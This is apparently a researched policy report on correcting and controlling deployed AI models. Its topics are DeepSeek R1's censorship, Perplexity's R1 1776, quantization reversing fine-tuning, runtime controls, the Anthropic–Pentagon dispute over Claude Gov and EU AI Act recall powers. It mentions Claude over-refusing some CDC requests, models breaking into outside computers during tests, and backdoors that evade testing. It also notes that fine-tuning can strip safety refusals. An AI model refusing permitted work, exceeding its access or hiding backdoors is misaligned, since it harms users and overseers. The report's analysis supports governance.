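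That number doesn't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored. So they wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics, and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 topics. It censored two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

R1 refused outright in only 2.7 percent of the censored answers in the large collection. In the rest, it recited the Chinese government's position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. A test that only looked for apologies would have missed nearly all of the censored answers. R1 skipped its usual reasoning both when it refused and when it recited the government's position.

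The researchers also ran the 10,030 prompts through Microsoft's cloud on DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek developed R1. V3 censored 13.4 percent of them, almost always by repeating the official position. These answers did not pass through DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters cannot explain the censorship.

Very little training can produce such behaviour. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same or improved. The censorship also spread to political topics that the 30 answers did not cover.

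The evidence on DeepSeek's smaller models conflicts. Naseh and colleagues found that each of the six censored fewer than 1 in 300 of the prompts. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found widespread political refusals in the largest of the six, which has 70 billion weights. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics and write six requests about each, then counts a topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. The different questions may explain the conflict, but neither team ran the other's test.

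### How Perplexity made R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. Its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then trained a classifier to recognise questions about these topics in several languages and used it to search its customers' prompts. The company kept only prompts from customers who had given permission, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*.

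This produced 40,000 prompts. Perplexity also needed a factual answer and a chain of reasoning for each, and called finding them one of its biggest challenges. The Decoder noted that the company had not disclosed its exact sources, so outsiders can't check the answers Perplexity used to correct R1, though they can download the resulting model.

When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, for example, the original R1 avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks, as eWeek reported.

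Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test questions in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged whether the model's answers were evasive or sanitised. The company also ran standard tests of mathematics and reasoning and reported that R1 1776 did as well as the original (*R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files).

### What independent tests found

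Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers, which supports Perplexity's main claim. They also got the original R1 to answer the same questions and had two OpenAI models choose the more accurate answer. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58 percent of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-4.1 judged that R1 1776 had wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. No person checked these verdicts. They suggest that uncensored answers can still be false, but they are only modest evidence that Perplexity's training introduced errors.

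Rager and colleagues found a different problem in the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The model refused none of the political topics they tested when stored at 16 bits per weight, but at 8 bits it refused requests in 10 groups of political topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests, while the 8-bit copy replied that it could not answer.

The rounded copy may have behaved like the original because rounding erased some of Perplexity's changes, as it did with the small changes made by unlearning. Rounding to 8 bits is finer than rounding to 4, so it would erase only the smallest changes. Rager and colleagues did not trace the cause.

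The problem also affected customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served a quantized one through its API. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The company's evaluation could not have revealed it, because it didn't test the version customers were using.

### One change, different verdicts

DeepSeek had no say in Perplexity's retraining of the model. A reader who wants to know what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would see the retraining as repairing a defect, while a Chinese official would presumably see it as removing a safeguard. Someone who distrusts both the Chinese and American governments might ask who chose the 40,000 replacement answers, especially given the model's patriotic name.

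Fine-tuning works equally well for purposes that far fewer people would defend. A person who can remove political refusals can also try to remove refusals to help with weapons, and the experiment with 30 examples suggests that adding censorship is as easy as removing it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, suggests that developers use licences to forbid harmful uses. R1's MIT licence contains no such ban. Even where a licence does, the ban is hard to enforce once copies circulate, and usually only the rights holder can enforce it.

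### Italy's order against the service

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies in Hangzhou and Beijing to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this response entirely unsatisfactory and opened an investigation.

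The order concerned the chatbot service and the data it collected. It did not require anyone to change R1's weights or delete copies of them. If the bank in the earlier example had downloaded R1 and run it on its own servers in Milan, its customers' questions would never have gone to DeepSeek, and the order would not have applied. The bank would still have been responsible under privacy law for the data it processed. It might also have had to check whether DeepSeek had trained the model lawfully, which the European Data Protection Board advises companies to do when they deploy somebody else's model.

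Downloading the model was a way to solve the privacy problem the Garante had identified. It would not help if the regulator objected to something in the weights, because every downloaded copy would contain it.

### What hosts and repositories can remove

A repository such as Hugging Face stores model files for others to download, while a host runs the model. Some companies do both, but how much control they have over a model depends greatly on which role they are playing.

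A host can monitor requests, filter answers, suspend a customer or stop running the model. These measures immediately affect everyone who depends on its servers. A repository can delete a file, make it harder to find, or suspend the account that uploaded it. It can also review a model's documentation before publication, though Partnership on AI warns that this would slow developers who publish in small steps. Since enforcement depends on user accounts, it works better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

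Deleting a file from a web page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. R1 1776's page on Hugging Face has listed 57,030 downloads in one month, 11 models fine-tuned from it and 12 quantized versions. If Hugging Face had deleted only Perplexity's files, those derived models would have remained until the site found and removed them too. Even then, copies on private computers would have kept running. Partnership on AI says the original developer effectively cannot decommission systems that others build on published weights.

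Removing a model from the main sites can still be worthwhile, because many people will not search for it elsewhere and few can run a model with 671 billion weights at home. If all the large hosts stopped serving such a model, most casual users would lose access, though a determined group with its own servers and a saved copy would still be able to use it.

### Whether corrections reach derived models

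A provider can also publish better weights and hope others adopt them. DeepSeek released a revised R1 in May 2025, but this did not change R1 1776, which Perplexity had built from the January weights. To benefit from the revision, Perplexity would have had to repeat its training on the new weights or transfer its changes to them. Anyone who had built on R1 1776 would then have had to do the same.

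No study has measured how often developers of derived models do this. The closest evidence comes from *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), which examined 325 model families whose developers keep training code on GitHub and publish the finished models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days, and some never did.

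In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4 percent of the families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and came with long delays. Work often stopped on one site while it continued on the other. The developer of an Indonesian language model, for example, kept updating the GitHub version in the summer of 2020 but left the Hugging Face version untouched for three months. He then copied over only a few of the changes.

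Ajibode and colleagues compared the timing of changes, many of them to documentation, and did not trace individual repairs, so their figure of 15.82 days does not directly measure how fast a correction to R1 would reach R1 1776. But if developers often fail to keep their own two versions synchronized, outside developers are unlikely to update their derived models more reliably. An outside developer may not know that a correction exists, and has to test whether it damages the behaviour they trained in. Later corrections therefore probably reach some actively maintained models and miss most of the abandoned ones.

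The same lack of connection can stop a fault from spreading. If Naseh and colleagues are right, DeepSeek's smaller models, which were trained on R1's answers, inherited little of its censorship.

### Controls that remain outside the model

If nobody can count on correcting every copy, regulators might focus instead on the computers that run them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 measures that act while a model runs. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying customers. Seven help verify what is running, and seven restrict it with tools such as output filters, usage limits and suspension.

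Ansari rated each measure using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or use, two could follow within about two to three years, two need more research, and one is speculative. The first 15 wouldn't necessarily satisfy a regulator. Cloud companies already record where they process a request, for instance, but their records don't prove which physical machine did the work.

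Ansari then considered who might try to defeat the measures: the developer, the company deploying the model, the user or someone who fine-tunes it, each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 measures are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that deploys a model on its own servers.

Fine-tuning affects the restrictions unevenly, depending on where they sit:

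| Where the restriction sits | Example | After fine-tuning | On a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | A trained refusal | The fine-tuner can remove it | The owner can remove it |
| In software that connects the model to tools | A rule that blocks certain actions | It can persist if someone else controls the software | The owner can switch it off |
| On the host's platform | A separate filter, a usage limit or account suspension | It can persist | It is absent |

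A host that offers R1 1776 can therefore filter the model's output itself, and Perplexity's retraining does not disable that filter. Ansari still rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately capable fine-tuner, because he scores each measure as a whole and gives no credit for the parts that still work. Readers who care mainly about hosted models could reasonably rate filters higher. For models on private machines, even his low rating may be too high, since he notes that no shared monitoring exists there.

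The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 measures for technical readiness and gave five of them the same score. The distinction between controls inside and outside the model is more reliable than the individual scores, because it follows from what a fine-tuner can change.

### Filtering the data before release

Nobody can take back published weights, so the surest time to act is before publication. Partnership on AI suggests a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model only through an API and publishes the weights if no serious problem appears. Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start.

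*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this second idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. Software flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in some versions a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

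In a later and more important test, the researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens of text over 10,000 training steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. They outperformed earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining and rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps, by more than a factor of ten.

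The likely reason is that a model that has never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to recover, so an attacker has to supply the knowledge and pay for the training. In Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments, by contrast, retraining on some facts brought back others because the information had never left the weights.

However, filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the context. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what its developers left out. The models were also about a hundredth the size of R1, and a larger one might infer more from harmless biology texts. Test questions are only a stand-in for the practical ability to make a weapon. Filtering must come before pretraining, so it can't help with R1 or any other model already public.

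Filtering the original training data would also do little about political censorship. A developer can leave out the specialised knowledge that biological weapons require, but R1 already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it avoided, as the researchers found when they got it to answer them. A few dozen training examples can teach a model to avoid a subject, and filtering the original data can't stop a later developer from adding them.

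### Independent correction and continuity

Because R1's weights are public, DeepSeek cannot recall the model, but others have been able to find and repair faults without its permission. Perplexity used the weights to retrain R1 as R1 1776. Rager and colleagues then compared R1 1776 at two numerical precisions and found a fault that Perplexity had missed. If the model had been available only through an API, they could have noticed the refusals but would have had to rely on the company to explain the cause. Partnership on AI also lists greater accountability, competition and safety research among the benefits of open models.

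Open weights also protect customers from a provider's decisions. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it, and its API customers face fixed end dates for the models they use. A business that has saved R1's weights can run the January 2025 version for as long as it has suitable hardware, even if DeepSeek closes or a government blocks its service. The business can also repeat an old test on exactly the same weights. Few customers of hosted models can be sure of doing the same.

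In return, the business has to do the maintenance that a provider would otherwise do. If the bank ran its own copy of R1, it would have to follow DeepSeek's releases, decide which repairs it needed, install them and test the quantized copy that its customers use. Otherwise, its assistant would keep every fault that R1 had on the day of the download.

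## Claude on classified networks: a model its maker says it cannot alter

A business that runs its own copy of R1 is safe from unwanted changes because DeepSeek published the weights. A provider can offer similar protection without publishing the weights, by supplying a copy of its model for servers the provider cannot reach. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude this way in March 2025, in special versions named Claude Gov. In 2026 the department excluded Claude from its systems, partly because it feared that Anthropic could interfere with the model. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed account of how much control a provider keeps over a model it has delivered.

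### Two restrictions and a deadline

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

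In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil, and the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

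On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted.

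On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this ban. Hegseth issued the formal decisions on 3 March under two different laws. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, a period that ended on 1 September. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

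### What Anthropic could still change

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the decision. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or *backdoors* (secret ways to control it).

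Anthropic replied with declarations from two executives, who stated that its staff cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, or see what the department types into it. The model does not degrade by itself, because its weights stay the same. Anthropic can supply a new model, but the cloud provider and the department test it first, and the department decides when to install it. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic does not receive the scores.

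This evidence comes from an interested party, but the government did not rebut it and changed its position. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of updates. In later filings the government's lawyers said the department feared a "poisoned" new version and that real-time access was not its true concern.

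Anthropic overstated one point in its declaration when it said that nobody can update Claude like ordinary software, and that the company must train a new model to replace the old one completely. Fine-tuning can change an existing model's weights. This makes little difference to the department, because somebody would still have to deliver, test and install the new weights.

Anthropic's influence over the department's copy therefore depends on when the company acts:

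| Kind of influence | What Anthropic could do | How the department could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a running copy | Nothing, on the evidence in the California case | No response needed |
| Supplying the next version | Deliver weights that behave differently, deliberately or by accident | Test them and keep the old version if they fail |
| Training in restrictions before delivery | Make the model refuse certain requests | Test for refusals, then ask for different weights or choose another supplier |

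A restriction in a contract is separate from one in the model's weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing Claude Gov's usage policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. But a company can also train a model to refuse what its contract forbids. The best-documented refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and outside partners to permit the uses the agency needed.

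The department tests new models with prompts that imitate real work. If a trained restriction makes a model refuse one realistic request in 100, testing 500 prompts drawn at random from such requests has more than a 99 percent chance of revealing it. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests, and a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase might go undetected in any number of them.

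The fear of a poisoned version has some technical basis, because the experiments on conditional misalignment had already produced models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved in particular contexts. But the same risk exists with any supplier whose model the customer cannot fully inspect. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in California rested on distrust of the company.

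### Judge Lin's ruling in California

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of the US law on the armed forces. The section defines this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read the definition as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but saw no reason to suspect that the company would sabotage its own model.

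Lin also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, such as replacing Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

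Lin concluded that the security argument was a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as hostile in his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had also denied the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

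The government won on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical military system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer is not neutral, since he filed a brief for the government in the parallel case, but a commander does need to know in advance whether a system will carry out a task. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but it is little evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage the one it had supplied.

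### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

Hegseth's other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it directly in a federal appeals court. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

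The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show the whole list requires a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed because people can manipulate something without bad intent. On this reading, manipulating a product means arranging, operating or controlling it, so Anthropic manipulates the way Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did so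 with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but held that its motive did not matter.

The majority reasoned that Anthropic could use training to enforce the limits in its contract, so a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the phrase from Katsas, who pointed to tasks that Claude had already refused for government users and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

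By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. So the ruling does not contradict the company's evidence that it has no remote switch.

The evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat is weaker. Anthropic resolved the refusals that the majority cited, which probably include those at the CDC, which used a different version of Claude. In the dispute about the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software vendor. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection. These events show that training can restrict a model and that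 a supplier may ask awkward questions, but not how Claude Gov would respond to a lawful military order.

Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

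The way companies make language models strengthens her objection. Every provider of a chat assistant uses training to make some answers more likely and others less likely, and most train their models to refuse some requests. If this is manipulation regardless of motive, the word barely distinguishes one supplier from another. The secretary's power is then limited mainly by his other findings, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would work. The majority answers that a good motive does not help someone whose weapon fails to fire. Both points can be right, and the choice between them depends on how much Congress meant to leave to the secretary's judgement.

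### How far the rulings conflict

The two readings of the statutes are compatible, since one law requires an adversary and the other covers any person. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority in Washington found that the department had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Lin required notice before the exclusion, but the majority accepted prompt notice afterwards with a chance to contest the decision. The courts may have differed partly because Lin also had to judge Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business with the company.

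Lin's court issued a permanent injunction, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026),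 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not yet decided whether to grant a rehearing.

### Protection from changes, and slower repairs

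The isolation that keeps Anthropic from interfering with Claude Gov also keeps it from repairing the model quickly. If the company discovered that a model on its own servers mistranslated a military term, it could add a filter or switch an alias to a corrected snapshot the same day. The same fault in Claude Gov would remain on the department's systems until Anthropic had trained new weights, the cloud provider and the department had tested them, and the department had installed them. In the meantime, whoever runs the product could add a warning to the system prompt or stop using Claude for translation.

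Anthropic might also be slow to learn of the fault, because it sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores and has to rely on the department's reports. In the summer of 2025, the company took weeks to trace three faults on its own service, where it had far more information.

Anthropic also cannot withdraw an isolated model in an emergency. In June 2026 it suspended Fable 5 for all customers because it had no other way to comply with the export controls. But if it found a dangerous flaw in a copy on the department's systems, it could only warn the department and offer a replacement.

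This is a large part of the appeal for a military customer. After the break in February, the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic had no technical way to stop it. In the same dispute, a customer using a model hosted by the provider would have depended on the provider's goodwill, its contract or a court to keep its access.

The length of the delay depends mostly on the customer. It can be short if a department tests quickly and has a procedure for urgent repairs, but a department that treats every new version as a threat may keep a known fault for months. Testing less would speed up repairs but make a harmful change easier to miss.

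### Swapping the model and changing the work around it

Some agencies cut off Claude within hours. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The models were gone from the Treasury by the end of the following week.

Finding replacements for classified work took longer. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

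| Step | Time after 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| First agencies block Claude | The same day |
| Treasury no longer offers it | About a week |
| Pentagon has agreements with eight other companies for classified systems | No more than nine weeks |
| Deadline for removing Claude from the department's systems | About six months |

The difference between a day and six months reflects how deeply each organisation had built Claude into its work. An organisation can block a chat assistant with little more than a change to a website or a firewall. The department and national security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Software for such tasks may rely on prompts written for Claude and on answers in a particular format. A new model may respond to the same prompts differently, so somebody has to rewrite them, repeat the tests, retrain the staff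 and check the new model's security.

Organisations also have to find out where they use the old model. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products for the government and had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude's help. Removing the model does not settle what should happen to that work, because a program that Claude helped to write contains none of Claude's weights and runs just as well without the model.

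The 180-day deadline is weak evidence of how long the work took, because officials chose it and the court cases interrupted part of the government's plan. Not every agency moved away from Anthropic, either. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using the company's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

Contractors continue to search for uses of Claude while the designation remains in force. Software they bought from a supplier may send some requests to Claude without their knowledge. Lawyers therefore advise contractors to look for indirect uses as well as their own before certifying that their work for the department is free of Anthropic's products.

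## Laws that require a model to be changed: the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI can both require a company to change a model that the public already uses. The EU's rules for models apply mainly to the company that trains the model, while China's apply to whoever offers a service built on it. By contrast, Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, but the US government only excluded Claude from its systems.

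### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, which took about three times that many operations to train, would count. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a *systemic risk*, one that could significantly affect the EU as a whole. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

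Article 93 lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to a provider, according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 93* page. It may ask the provider to comply with basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

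Article 93 does not specify where in the system a provider has to act. If the Commission feared that a model helped people carry out cyberattacks, the provider could propose a filter like Fable's, unlearning, or limiting access to vetted customers. The Commission may discuss the options with the provider before it makes a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, which could include keeping a filter running, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

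The AI Act is more lenient with older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, they don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn something if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases. OpenAI plans to shut down the last dated versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, almost seven months before the deadline. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so these exceptions don't affect the Munich court's order on song lyrics.

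### What a recall could reach

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems, which are complete products. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act does not define either term for models, but the Commission would probably interpret them similarly.

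For a hosted model, both measures would mean cutting off access in the EU. The provider would have to close its own API to European customers and get Amazon, Microsoft and other hosts to do the same. Every European product built on the model would need a different model, as happened worldwide when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. If the fault affected only one snapshot, the provider could withdraw only that snapshot.

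A developer can withdraw a model that others have downloaded, but cannot fully recall it. DeepSeek, for example, cannot disable copies of R1 on other companies' servers. It might still comply by deleting its files and asking known users to stop using the model, even if thousands of copies kept running, because the definition of a recall depends on what a measure aims to do.

Article 93 would not bind the bank in the earlier example if it ran its own copy of R1, because the bank is not the model's provider. The bank's assistant is an AI system, which is covered by separate rules. National authorities enforce those rules for most systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

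### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office first used them that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor use of their models. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training material.

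Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. A request can be the first step towards an investigation, but it does not mean that a company has broken the law.

Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in the summer when their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The Office had judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

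Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the rules did not yet apply to a model it was still testing.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. These evaluations need skilled staff, and a Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at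 least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not used Article 93 to restrict or recall a model by early December 2026. It has called informal technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice", so some changes to models may never appear in a published decision.

### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

The European Commission can use Article 93 only against a model's provider. Under its guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

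A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training, and *C* is the number of operations. The factor of 6 covers about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how the weights should change.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights and a company fine-tunes all of them on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the company would have to train the model on almost 8 trillion tokens, a third of the 24 trillion that the original training would have required.

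If a developer doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The company's fine-tuning would use about 1/800 of the lower threshold.

The rule leaves out changes like Perplexity's R1 1776. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that, according to its published figures, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for R1 is at least 1.1 × 10²⁴. Perplexity trained on 40,000 prompts with answers. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

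By this indicator, Perplexity would not be the provider of R1 1776, although it changed how the model answers questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek would be the provider of R1, but it has no control over Perplexity's version. A request under Article 93 might therefore reach nobody who could correct R1 1776. The Commission could still treat Perplexity as a provider in an individual case, because the one-third rule is only an indicator and the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers more certainty, stating that they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they cross the one-third threshold.

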